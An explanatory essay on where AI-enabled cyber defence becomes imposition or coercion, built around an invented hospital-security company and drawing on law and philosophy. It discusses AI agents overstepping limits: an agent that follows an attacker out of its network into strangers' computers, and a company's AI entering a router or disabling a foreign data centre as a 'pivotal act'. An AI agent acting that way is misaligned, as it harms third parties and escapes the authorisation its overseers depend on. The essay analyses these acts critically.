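# Where AI-enabled defence ends and imposition on others begins

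## What counts as defence, and four questions for judging it

AI-enabled defence is the use of artificial intelligence to prevent, detect, block or undo attacks on computers or countries. Examples include a software firm using a model to search its own code for mistakes, and a security contractor whose AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) watch a client's network overnight. A government that used AI against both missiles and hackers would also be practising it. Much of this work affects only the defender, but some affects people who never asked for protection, either because attackers reach victims through their machines or because the defender sees those people's plans as the threat. Soldiers, legislators and security companies disagree about how far a defender may go in acting on such people.

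An invented company covers most of the range. It protects hospitals from cyberattacks and leaves the bulk of the work to AI. Over the years it does six things:

- Act A: it patches its own servers, using an agent that finds weak settings and outdated programs and repairs them.
- Act B: its AI examines the open-source software that it uses (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and finds flaws that nobody had noticed.
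- Act C: it patrols the networks of member hospitals, which pay it to do so.
- Act D: a hacked router belonging to a stranger is attacking one of the hospitals. The company's AI gets into the router and deletes the malware.
- Act E: the company comes to fear the AI inside a foreign data centre, and it disables the data centre.
- Act F: a government adopts the service and turns it into a shield for the whole country.

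The company would sincerely describe all six acts as defence. Almost anyone would agree about act A, but few people outside the company would agree about act E without hearing much more.

### Purpose, tool and place

People call an act defensive because of its purpose (to stop an attack), its tools (a firewall, a patch, an antivirus program) or its location (the defender's own property). Act A is defensive in all three ways, because the company wants to keep attackers out, patching is not a way to attack anyone, and the company owns the servers. Act E may be just as defensive in purpose, since the company wants hospitals to keep running, but it happens on someone else's property and requires tools a saboteur would use.

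The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12* (2018 edition), the US armed forces' doctrine for operations in computer networks, classifies a mission as offensive or defensive "based only on the intent or objective of the issuing authority", regardless of the actions, forces or software involved. Defensive missions therefore include "response actions", which take place outside the defended network and without the permission of the affected system's owner. Some of these may amount to a use of force, with physical destruction of enemy equipment. Two teams could send the same command to the same foreign server, one on a defensive mission and the other on an offensive one.

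The Joint Chiefs require a properly coordinated military order for response actions, even those labelled defensive, along with careful thought about scope and rules of engagement. Their doctrine classes a mission outside friendly networks as defensive only if it aims to counter an ongoing or imminent threat, and as offensive otherwise. Act E would probably fail that test, because the company fears what the AI in the data centre might do some day.

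For private companies, Congress chose a test that considers ownership as well as purpose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a "defensive measure" as anything applied to an information system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorised access to or substantially harms a system belonging to somebody else, unless a body entitled to consent has done so. Act D falls outside this definition once the company's AI enters the router, however good the result. A measure that slightly affects a stranger's machine without entering it would still fit, though other laws may forbid it.

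Practising lawyers also draw the line by location. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) advises companies that they may generally do what they like inside their own network and that anything beyond it carries legal risk. One example is a digital tripwire hidden in a file, which reports the address of whoever opens the file. This is lawful on the defender's own network. But if a thief copies the file and the tripwire still reports from the thief's computer, the defender may have broken the main American anti-hacking statute, even though the tool and its purpose are the same.

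The tool used is the poorest guide to whether an action counts as defence. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an organisation that uses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself, to discover a flaw in ransomware, the malicious software criminals use to lock a victim's files. The organisation may use the discovery to clean its own machines, but it would break the law if it used it against the criminals' servers.

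Security companies also disagree among themselves about what counts as defence, judging by Defense One's *US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate*. Google executives argue that removing the infrastructure hackers operate from is defensive because it hinders attacks on American and allied systems. Ryan Anschutz, who leads incident response at IBM's X-Force, wonders whether merely fingerprinting an attacker counts as offensive. Philip George of Merlin Cyber sees room to discuss laws that would let a company take down infrastructure that targets it. He prefers to call this a "counter-response" because "counter-attack" carries "a lot of weight". Since these labels vary with the speaker, they are a weak basis for judging what a company did to someone else.

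### The four questions

It is more useful to judge an act by what it does and to whom, using four questions in order: whose system does the act touch, did they agree, what do they lose or become unable to decide, and who authorised it? Purpose remains a necessary condition, because an act that stops no attack is not defence. In *Active Cyber Defense*, a 2017 chapter that borrows its concepts from air defence, Denning and Strawser class retaliation as offence because it serves mainly to harm the source of a past attack. Their distinctions between kinds of cyber defence closely resemble the first three questions.

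**Whose system does the act touch?** The US Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023) notes that no part of cyberspace is stateless and every part has an owner. If an act touches only the defender's own systems, it is hardening, which means making those systems harder to attack. Act A is hardening. In other cases it can be hard to tell whose systems an act touches, because attackers route their operations through hijacked company servers, university networks and personal devices, and an attacker's cloud virtual machine may share its hardware with unwitting customers. These owners and customers are third parties, meaning they are not the defender, the attacker or partners who have consented.

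**Did they agree?** A consenting partner is a person, firm or state that has agreed to a defender's protection and can withdraw. Denning and Strawser call a defence cooperative if the network's owner knows of and consents to every effect on it. Antivirus updates qualify because customers permit the installation. But consent covers only those who give it. Denning and Strawser imagine a group of network owners who agree to block an address that sends both hostile and legitimate traffic. The block also affects the legitimate sender, who did not agree to it.

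Defenders may want to fill such a gap by guessing that any owner of an infected computer would rather have the malware stopped. This guess is hard to dispute, and it helps to show that the owner loses little, but the owner still has not been asked.

**What do they lose, or become unable to decide?** Denning and Strawser describe some familiar losses. Collecting and sharing threat information can compromise privacy, blocking traffic can cut off legitimate communication, and disabling the source of an attack can shut down a system that somebody needs. They also warn that a defensive act could kill if it disrupted a computer controlling life support, a risk the hospital company would have to take seriously. They conclude that an act may not be permissible if the defender cannot reasonably foresee the scope of its effects.

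The question also covers who gets to decide. The owner of the router in act D may lose nothing he would miss, but somebody else has decided what runs on his equipment. In act E, the owners of the data centre lose their computers and, with them, the choice of whether to keep developing their AI. Any claim about loss also needs a baseline, the situation the act is compared with. A criminal had already taken control of the router in act D, so its owner looks worse off if the baseline is before that intrusion and better off if it is after.

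**Who authorised it?** Authorisation is permission from a body, other than the defender, that is entitled to give it. A defender needs an outside check partly because attribution, the work of finding out who is behind an attack, often goes wrong when the attacking machine is itself a victim. Act D has a recent public-sector counterpart. In April 2026 the FBI announced that it had covertly sent shutdown commands to thousands of routers around the world to expel Russian state-backed hackers. Defense One notes that this required a court's authorisation and that private companies have no such authority. The court's permission gave the act a separate justification, from a body outside the FBI, but did not mean that the routers' owners had consented.

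The answers to these questions can conflict, as they did in an older case. In April 2011 the FBI, the US Department of Justice and the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium acted against Coreflood, a network of more than two million hijacked computers that harvested passwords and financial information. A federal court in Connecticut allowed the consortium to replace the criminals' control servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer made contact, the new servers sent a command that stopped the malicious code, and they repeated it after each reboot. The computers' users had not agreed to this, so Denning and Strawser class this step as noncooperative. They also judge that it carried virtually no risk of harm, since only the malicious code stopped running. Officials chose not to delete that code, partly because deletion might have damaged the computers in unforeseen ways, and left removal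 to the owners. In act D, the hospital company goes further than the FBI did, because it deletes and does so without a court's permission.

On the facts given so far, the company's six acts would get roughly these answers:

| Act | Whose system | Did they agree? | What others lose or cannot decide | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patches its own servers | The company's | Yes | Nothing | No outside permission needed |
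| B: finds flaws in open-source software | The company's copy of code that others maintain and use | The maintainers did not ask for it | Some control over when and how a flaw comes to light | No outside permission needed to read public code |
| C: patrols member hospitals | The hospitals' | The hospitals did; staff and patients perhaps not | Some privacy, some control over their own networks | The hospitals, by contract |
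| D: cleans a stranger's router | The stranger's | No | The say over what runs on the router; its service, if deletion goes wrong | Nobody |
| E: disables a foreign data centre | A foreign owner's | No | The data centre and the choice to develop the AI | Nobody |
| F: becomes a national shield | The country's own, with effects on other states | Its government did; other states did not | Possibly other states' ability to deter an attack | The government, for its own territory |

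### Effect, imposition and coercion

The fourth column of the table mixes things of quite different importance. An effect is any difference an act makes to somebody. If a woman repaints her brown front door green, this has an effect on the man across the street, who now sees a different colour, but nothing of his has changed and he can do everything he could do before.

An imposition changes someone's situation or options without their agreement, whether or not it harms them. Suppose the woman trims the man's hedge while he is on holiday. Even if she does it well and saves him a day's work, it is an imposition, because the hedge is his and she didn't ask him.

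Coercion is the narrower case in which force, threat or loss of control takes away a choice that was the other person's to make. The woman tells the man that she will slash his tyres unless he cuts the hedge down. He had the right to decide whether to keep it, and now he can keep it only by risking damage that she had no right to threaten.

Act D resembles the trimmed hedge. It is an imposition even if the router's owner is later grateful. Whether it is also coercive depends on what coercion requires, and philosophers and courts disagree about that. Act E is a much clearer candidate for coercion, because the company uses force to end a project that others had chosen. On a large enough scale, it would be what writers on AI risk call a pivotal act, a single drastic act meant to stop anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe.

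The front-door example makes the border between effect and imposition look clearer than it is. Suppose the woman fits a stronger lock and a burglar tries the man's house instead. His risk has gone up and she did not ask him, but few people would say she owed it to him to keep the weak lock. Here too, whether she has imposed on him depends largely on the baseline.

An act can impose on others without being wrong. Denning and Strawser discuss Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets and can drop debris on people below who had no say. They argue that a defender may impose a small risk on some civilians to protect many more from a greater harm, but not if the debris would do damage out of proportion to the lives saved. The defender owes a justification to those who did not consent, and the greater their loss, the stronger it must be.

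### What AI adds

Defenders faced all of this before they had AI. One change is that the same model can now often both find a flaw and exploit it. In tests that Forescout, a security firm, ran on 50 models in 2026, every model completed two benchmark tasks in vulnerability research, and half wrote a simple exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) without help. A year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026), 55% of models had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% at developing exploits. Only two of the 2026 models produced an exploit in a more complex scenario, and Forescout sells protection, so the results are better evidence that models are improving than of what an attacker could do to a well-kept hospital network. The AI that the invented company uses in act B may therefore already have much of the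 skill needed for act D.

Agents also act faster, and on more machines at once, than people can review. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that continuously scans an organisation's network and has advance permission to take certain countermeasures. An attacker has taken over a switch or server inside that network, and the agent queries the compromised device like any other system. If the agent then follows the attacker out of the network and acts on the outside computers the attacker is using, the organisation may face criminal and civil claims for unauthorised access, even though no employee decided to leave the network. In the hospital company example, this is a move from act C to act D within seconds, without anyone asking whose computer the agent was acting on. Anyone who deploys such an agent has to work through the four questions beforehand and use the answers to limit where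 it may go, what it may do there, and when it must wait for a person.

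## How to tell whether a defensive act coerces someone

Most people would accept that coercing someone needs a good reason, so it matters whether a defender has coerced the people his acts reach or has only affected them. Philosophers have several tests for this, and international lawyers have others for what one state does to another. The tests often disagree about the same act. Four cases from the hospital company's business bring out the differences:

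- The router: this is act D, and the company tells nobody that its AI has cleaned the stranger's router.
- The refusal: the company has a tool that stops a new kind of ransomware. A hospital outside its membership asks for a copy, and the company says no.
- The cut-off: a member hospital has dismissed its own security staff and depends on the company. The company announces that it will end the service at midnight unless the hospital hands over its patients' records, which the company wants for training its AI.
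- The data centre: this is act E, and the company does not contact the owners first.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces his account to six conditions, all of which must hold, and the cut-off can meet all six. The company (1) wants to keep the hospital from holding on to its records and (2) sends it a message (3) saying that, if the hospital holds on to them, the company will do something that makes this worse than giving them up. The hospital (4) believes the message and (5) gives up the records, (6) partly to avoid what the company said it would do.

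On this account, the company coerces nobody in the router and data-centre cases, because it says nothing to the owners and leaves them nothing to decide. It also doesn't coerce the hospital if the hospital refuses and loses its protection, because Nozick counts only threats that work. Most philosophers agree with him on this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a threat works may depend on its target's mood. The philosopher Grant Lamond suggests separating coercion, which succeeds, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. Coerciveness is more useful for judging a defender, because the company made the same threat whether or not the hospital gave in.

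An offer can have the same form as a threat. A travel agent who tells a customer that she will get no holiday unless she pays is, like someone making a threat, attaching an unwelcome consequence to a choice he wants to prevent. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A customer who does not pay gets no holiday, which is how things stood before, so the agent has made her an offer. A man who refuses to give a robber his wallet gets hurt, which would not normally happen, so the robber has made a threat.

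Losing its protection at midnight is the worse outcome for the hospital. If its contract runs for three more years, that is worse than it had reason to expect, so the company has threatened it. But if the contract was going to expire at midnight anyway, the company has offered to renew it on harsh terms.

*Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, discusses a similar example from Nozick. A drug dealer tells a regular customer that from now on he will sell only if the customer beats somebody up. Nozick thinks the dealer has threatened to withhold the drugs, because the customer expected to buy them as usual. A stranger making the same proposal would only be making an offer. The handout questions whether the customer's expectation makes the proposal a threat. A shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it steeply has made its customers a bad offer, but surely not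 a threat.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar objection and suggested a different baseline. The same course's handout on him, also called *Coercion* (2026), names it the "subtraction baseline". This baseline is the situation as it would be without the proposer's contribution. Without the dealer there would be no drugs, so the dealer makes an offer. Frankfurt thought the dealer could still be coercing his customer, because an offer can coerce someone who depends on the person making it and has to pay an unfair price for something he needs. The hospital is in that position. Frankfurt's approach also explains why a security company that raises its fees by a tenth does not coerce its members, even though they expected to keep paying the old rate.

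A security company that simply refuses to share a tool makes no proposal, so its refusal cannot be a threat. The case is harder to judge if the company attaches a condition. Nozick imagines a drowning man and a passer-by who will rescue him only on certain terms. The passer-by is making a threat if people there normally rescue strangers, and an offer if they normally let strangers drown. Honest people would disagree about whether security companies normally share emergency tools with hospitals that don't pay them.

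David Zimmerman, another philosopher, looks instead at how the person came to need the offer. In his example, an employer offers a destitute man on an island work for a pittance. This may be a mere offer, but Zimmerman calls it coercive if the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats. By his reasoning, the company would coerce the outside hospital if it persuaded every other supplier not to serve the hospital and then named its terms. According to Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Joel Feinberg goes further and thinks an offer can coerce whenever it leaves a person no choice but to comply or suffer something unacceptable, even if the person making the offer did nothing to cause the need.

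Nozick also separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. If he would rather keep it open and has committed to closing it only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close a unionized factory anyway and wants them to know, he is warning them. Similarly, a security company that tells its members it will drop anyone who connects a certain badly made heart monitor is warning them if it would drop them for its own safety, and threatening them if it adopted the rule to make connecting the monitor unattractive.

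### What the other person was entitled to

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick illustrates the difference with a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the owner would have beaten him anyway, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not being beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

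Michael Gorr argued that if people's preferences help decide whether an act is coercive in some cases, they should settle every case. That test would count too much as coercion, because people can prefer almost anything. A customer would rather have free electricity, so by Gorr's measure a utility that cuts off people who do not pay would be coercing them.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) instead proposes a two-part test with a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which Wertheimer often takes to mean that it would violate his rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. In the cut-off, the hospital has a right to the service because its contract has three years left, and it can hardly hire a replacement at a few hours' notice with patients on the wards. If the company had given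 a year's notice and had four competitors in town, the same demand might still violate the contract, but the hospital could reasonably refuse it.

Wertheimer's test gives sensible results when people agree on who is entitled to what. When they do not, they can apply it correctly and still disagree about whether an act is coercive, because they start from different baselines. Suppose the company, instead of disabling the foreign data centre, threatens to switch off the AI there unless the owners do. The owners believe they have a right to run the AI, so they consider the threat coercive. The company believes that nobody has a right to run an AI that dangerous, so it does not. Critics call this kind of account circular because a judge has to know whether an act is wrong before calling it coercive, and so cannot use the coercion to show that it was wrong.

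An officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot does not violate the gunman's rights, so by a moral baseline she does not coerce him. Many philosophers find this odd and would rather say that she coerces him and is right to. The same difficulty arises when a defender tells a hacker to disconnect or lose his server. Immanuel Kant thought coercion could be justified when it hindered a hindrance to freedom, as stopping a robbery does. Thomas Aquinas thought that only the whole people or a public official should hold the power to coerce, which would count against letting a private company use it.

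According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines can be useful and that the choice among them depends on what the claim of coercion is about.

### Force without a threat

Nozick's account leaves out the direct use of force, a large omission when judging an AI agent that acts without communicating. Kiener distinguishes volitional coercion, which presses someone to act in a certain way, from physical coercion, which acts on the person directly, for example by locking him up. Nozick studied the volitional kind because it raises puzzles about consent and blame. Three years before Nozick, J. R. Lucas had taken imprisonment as the model case of coercion. In his view, force is at work whenever something happens to a man that he does not want and cannot prevent, or when he cannot do what he otherwise could have done.

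Scott Anderson has since argued that force and threats belong together in an account of coercion. A prison confines people with both walls and penalties for escaping, and it works whichever of the two keeps a given inmate inside. He looks at whether one party uses a large advantage in power to limit what the other can do.

The data centre case is plainly coercive by this standard, because the owners wanted to develop an AI, could have done so, and now cannot. The router case is less clear, because the owner may be glad to lose the malware. He loses his say over what runs on his equipment, but the company's AI has not stopped him from doing anything he was trying to do. Anyone who defines coercion as using force, threat or loss of control to take away a choice that belonged to someone else agrees with Lucas about force and with Wertheimer about entitlement.

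### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, thinks that a person can lose freedom even if no one has done anything to him. The article *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes his definition of a dominating power as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that another person is in a position to make. A kind slave owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because their lives depend on his staying kind. Pettit thinks that only an outside check on the powerful person can end the domination, however good that person's intentions are.

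Under this test, if the company can end the service whenever it likes, it dominates the member hospital even before it makes any demand. It could end this domination by accepting a contract with a long notice period, giving the hospital the keys to its own systems, and making it easy to move to a competitor. The router's owner has a similar complaint if the company leaves itself a way back into the router. If the company deletes the malware, fixes the vulnerability and leaves, it has interfered once but may have no continuing power over him.

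The same article uses the example of a mugger to pose a dilemma for Pettit. If the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, almost everybody dominates somebody, since any strong person could rob a weaker one in an empty street. If domination begins only when the mugger attacks, the concept adds nothing to the idea of interference.

AI makes this problem worse. Forescout found that many models can now write a simple exploit unaided, and if that ability alone counted as domination, anyone with a good model would dominate every owner of a badly protected router. It seems more sensible to reserve the word for ongoing power over someone, such as having software already on their machine, controlling a service they cannot replace, or having secret access that no court or customer can end. This fits the hospital company better than a stranger with a laptop, but it departs from Pettit's basic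 definition.

### Stopping a risk and paying for it

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate the territory, but a few independents refuse to join and instead enforce their own rights. An independent who believes that one of the agency's clients has robbed him will take it on himself to punish the client.

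The agency could let the independent do this, check the facts afterwards, and punish him or make him pay if he got them wrong. But by then an innocent client may be seriously hurt or dead. Nozick therefore thinks there must be some probability of error, short of certainty, at which the agency may stop the independent until it has found out whether his complaint is true. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) adds that he thinks such private enforcement exposes others in the area to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it. He therefore thinks it must be prohibited, but that the agency must compensate the people it restrains, because it has taken away their means of looking after themselves. In chapter 5 he suggests that the cheapest way to do so is often to protect them against the agency's own clients.

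The hospital company is in a similar position. Suppose a small clinic runs an AI agent that breaks into any computer it suspects of attacking the clinic. The agent is often wrong, and one night it shuts down a scanner in a member hospital. By Nozick's reasoning, the company may block the agent, but it may not then leave the clinic undefended. At the least, the company should help the clinic with attacks that come through the members' networks.

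According to Nozick, a payment fully compensates a person for an act if it leaves him no worse off than he would have been had the act never happened. The router's owner may therefore need no payment, since cleaning the router has left him better off than leaving the malware in place would have done. Nozick admits that he skips the hard question of whether to measure from where someone was or from where he was heading if his position was already getting worse, as it is when his router has been hacked.

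Even if the company compensates the owners, it may still need their permission to enter. Nozick thinks that if anyone could cross other people's boundaries and pay afterwards, everyone would be afraid, and intruders could set the price of something the owner might have sold for more. He is more lenient when getting consent in advance is impossible or very costly, and a defender could argue that this is true of ten thousand infected routers with unknown owners.

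His argument does much less to justify shutting down the data centre. The independents are dangerous because of what they are already doing. In chapter 6 Nozick holds that one may not forbid an act merely because it makes a later wrong easier, if that wrong requires a further decision that the person has not made. This rule does not clearly cover an AI that might act by itself, since it might cause harm without any further decision by its owners. Even if others may therefore prohibit the data centre, its owners could still demand compensation.

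### Force, intervention and sovereignty

Three rules of international law that bind states may apply to a defensive act. They would cover the hospital company only if its acts counted as a government's, for instance because the government directed them. Suppose, then, that a government does the same four things to people in another country.

**Use of force.** Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Deleting malware from a router or declining to share a tool falls far short of force. Destroying a data centre is force. Lawyers are less certain about disabling one without physical damage, and many governments would compare the scale and effects of doing so with those of a conventional attack.

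A state that uses force may still claim self-defence under Article 51, but only against an armed attack. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defence*, explains that the International Court of Justice counts force as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious, whereas the United States counts any use of force. Several scholars would let a state act against an imminent attack, though others dispute this. Roscini would require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to do anything else. He finds no legal basis for using force against an attack that is merely possible, rather than under way or imminent. On his view, fear of what an AI may do some day would not justify force.

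Some defenders will want to weaken a rival's AI without destroying anything. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, argues that a state does not use force merely by restricting or preventing another state's ability to use AI-enabled force against it. His argument applies only if the action is non-forceful, has that defensive purpose, and has no adverse consequences for third states. He calls his thoughts "distinctly preliminary".

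Boothby claims only that making an enemy's weapons less useful does not turn an otherwise non-forceful action into force. He does not say which actions are non-forceful, and an action that is not force may still break another rule. He leaves open what follows if a defender deflects a missile and it lands in a neighbouring country. If a defender takes complete control of an enemy missile during a war and uses it against the enemy, he thinks there is a strong case that the defender is the attacker. He thinks there probably isn't if the defender only knocks the missile off course.

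**Unlawful intervention.** Most conflict between states in cyberspace consists of low-impact hacking, espionage and disinformation, according to Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace*. Such acts seldom count as force, so the rule against intervention matters more. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels, the International Court of Justice explained at paragraph 205 that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, including its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement by a group of experts of the law on cyber operations, applies the same principle in Rule 66.

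The court had also heard that the United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. It did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention. A government that threatened to withdraw a defensive AI service from a dependent ally would therefore have a reasonable legal defence, unless a treaty obliged it to continue the service.

It is an old question whether an act can be coercive without a demand. A government that wrecks another state's AI programme without saying anything has not told that state to choose anything. Jack Kenny, in a chapter of the volume edited by Cristiano and colleagues, examines whether the use of advanced AI in election interference challenges the "demanding" element of coercion. The British government took a broad view in 2022, when its attorney general, Suella Braverman, said coercion includes acts that deprive a state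 of its freedom of control over matters it may decide for itself, such as disabling hospital computer systems. On that view a silent act can be coercive, much as Lucas thought.

Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The manual's experts agreed that causing physical damage would violate sovereignty, and generally accepted that causing loss of function would too. They could not agree about operations with smaller effects, such as removing malware from a router.

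Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. France stated in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach its sovereignty. The United Kingdom denied in 2018 that sovereignty imposes any rule on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention, and it kept to this in 2022. Germany in 2021 and Canada in 2022 accepted such a rule but excluded operations with negligible effects. The African Union's 2024 common position makes no such exception and treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful. If a foreign agency removed malware from routers in Paris, London, Toronto and Nairobi without permission, the four governments might well disagree about whether it had broken international law.

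### The four cases compared

In the table, the legal rows assume that a government has acted abroad.

| Test | Cleaning the router | Refusing the tool | Threatening the cut-off | Disabling the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969): did a threat succeed? | No threat | No threat | Yes, if the hospital gives in | No threat |
| Wertheimer: did a threat violate rights and leave no reasonable choice? | No threat | No, unless the hospital had a right to the tool and faced a demand | Yes, given the contract and the deadline | No threat; an ultimatum could qualify |
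| Lucas and Anderson: did force or power stop someone doing something? | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pettit: does unchecked power remain? | Yes, if the company can return at will | Only if it controls the alternatives | Yes, even before the threat | Yes, over anyone else it could do this to |
| Nozick (1974): does the defender owe compensation? | Perhaps nothing | No | Yes, for breaking the contract | Yes, even if the risk justified stopping it |
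| Use of force | No | No | No | Yes, if it destroys equipment; otherwise disputed |
| Unlawful intervention | Probably not | No | Probably not, after *Nicaragua* | Yes, on the British view, if it takes a free decision from the state |
| Breach of sovereignty | Governments disagree | No | No | Yes, for states that accept the rule |

Simply refusing to share a tool is not coercive under any of these tests, provided the company has not made the other party's alternatives worse. On that condition, defenders can keep some of their tools private without coercing anyone, although a refusal can still be unkind or unwise.

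The tests differ most in how they classify the data centre case. The two accounts concerned only with threats treat it the same as the router case, even though the router's owner only had malware removed and the data centre's owners lost a business. Nozick's account covers when a person who acts under pressure acts unfreely, and the data centre's owners did not act at all. Using his 1969 account to police AI agents would have a perverse result: the company would coerce the owners by sending an ultimatum that they obeyed, but not by wrecking the machines without one. For acts carried out without warning, force and loss of control are therefore much better guides to coercion than threats.

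The law treats the cut-off more leniently than Wertheimer and Pettit might. The court in *Nicaragua* was dealing with states, which usually remain free to choose their trading partners. Wertheimer and Pettit consider how little choice the weaker side has, and a state whose hospitals all depend on one foreign AI service may have as little choice as the hospital does.

The purpose of the judgment also matters. Kiener reports that some philosophers, including Mitchell Berman, doubt that there is a single concept of coercion, because a threat may be serious enough for one purpose and too slight for another. If the hospital gives up its patients' records at midnight, the company has wronged it simply by making the demand. The validity of the hospital's signature on the new agreement depends on how desperate the hospital was. Whether the patients may blame the hospital depends on both its desperation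 and how much the disclosure harms them. A threat that excuses handing over a list of appointments may not excuse handing over psychiatric notes.

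## Hardening your own systems and finding flaws in other people's software

The hospital company needs nobody's permission to patch its own servers (act A) or to look for flaws in open-source software (act B), but both acts can affect other people. Attackers who give up on the company's servers may try a clinic instead, and the volunteers who maintain the software may spend their free time fixing the flaws the AI found.

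### The case for hardening without asking anyone

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for this kind of defence in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that do more to help people protect themselves than to help anyone do harm, provided that these do not concentrate power in a few hands.

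He thinks the two conditions support each other. Where attacking is easy, he expects either a long fight that ends with the strongest in charge, or a protector who takes over and stays. Where defending is easy, people can safely leave each other alone. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, when buildings filter their air and pocket testers can recognise a new virus almost at once. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

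Buterin made the same argument about computers in 2023, saying that the more secure the internet is, the less reason anyone has to invade people's privacy to hunt individual hackers. If the stranger in act D had secured his router, the company would have had no reason to enter it. Buterin also wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This is a good reason to let people harden their systems without asking, because a well-patched server gives its owner no power over anybody. The owner's trustworthiness therefore hardly matters, unlike that of a company that can enter other people's routers.

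But a defender can shut other people out while acting only on his own system. Large email providers protect their users from spam partly by distrusting mail from servers they do not know. Each provider filters only its own mail, yet Buterin complained in 2023 that the fight against spam had made it very hard to start a new provider or run one's own mail server. He made a similar complaint about websites that block people who use privacy services.

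Two of Buterin's other proposals go beyond leaving people free to harden their own systems. He suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. They would then owe it to others to harden their equipment, though they could still choose how. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports on a later essay, in which he asks for defensive technology that is "open and available to everyone" and would "mandate more diffusion", meaning that the law would force people to share technology. The hospital company coerces nobody by keeping its ransomware tool to itself, but a law that made it share the tool would impose on the company. Buterin may have good reasons for such a law, but the freedom to harden one's own systems does not justify it.

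### Where the attacker goes next

Fitting a stronger lock may send a burglar to the house next door. Economists have measured something similar with LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. The car carries no sticker, so thieves cannot tell which cars have a transmitter.

A hidden device like this cannot stop a thief from choosing the car, so *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) treats any fall in total thefts as a benefit to people other than the buyer. LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and other markets later, which let Ayres and Levitt compare theft rates in places with and without the service. They found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, a smaller one in the rest of the state, and little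 change in other crimes. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports their estimate of one fewer theft each year for every three devices in a central city.

The police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. They also used LoJack's signals to find garages that break up stolen cars for parts, including 53 in Los Angeles. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, each additional LoJack benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, and that its buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit. By that estimate, the neighbours owed the buyer something, because too few people will buy a device that mostly protects others.

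The result depends on thieves not knowing which cars have the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains why with a simple model of a thief, who steals a car if

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C

Here B is what a garage pays him for the car, P is the chance he gets caught before delivering it, J is what going to jail would cost him, and C is the cost of finding and taking the car.

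Suppose, with invented figures, that B is $1,000, J is $10,000 and C is $300, and that P is 5% for an ordinary car and 50% for a car with LoJack. The thief expects to gain $950 − $500 = $450 from an ordinary car, which is more than C, so he steals it. If one car in ten has LoJack and he cannot tell which, P rises to 9.5% for every car. He then expects to lose $45 before counting the cost of the theft, so he steals none of them. If the protected cars carry a sticker, he avoids those and steals the others as before. With fewer cars coming in, the garages may also pay him more for each unprotected one, which would leave the owners of unprotected cars worse off than before anyone bought LoJack.

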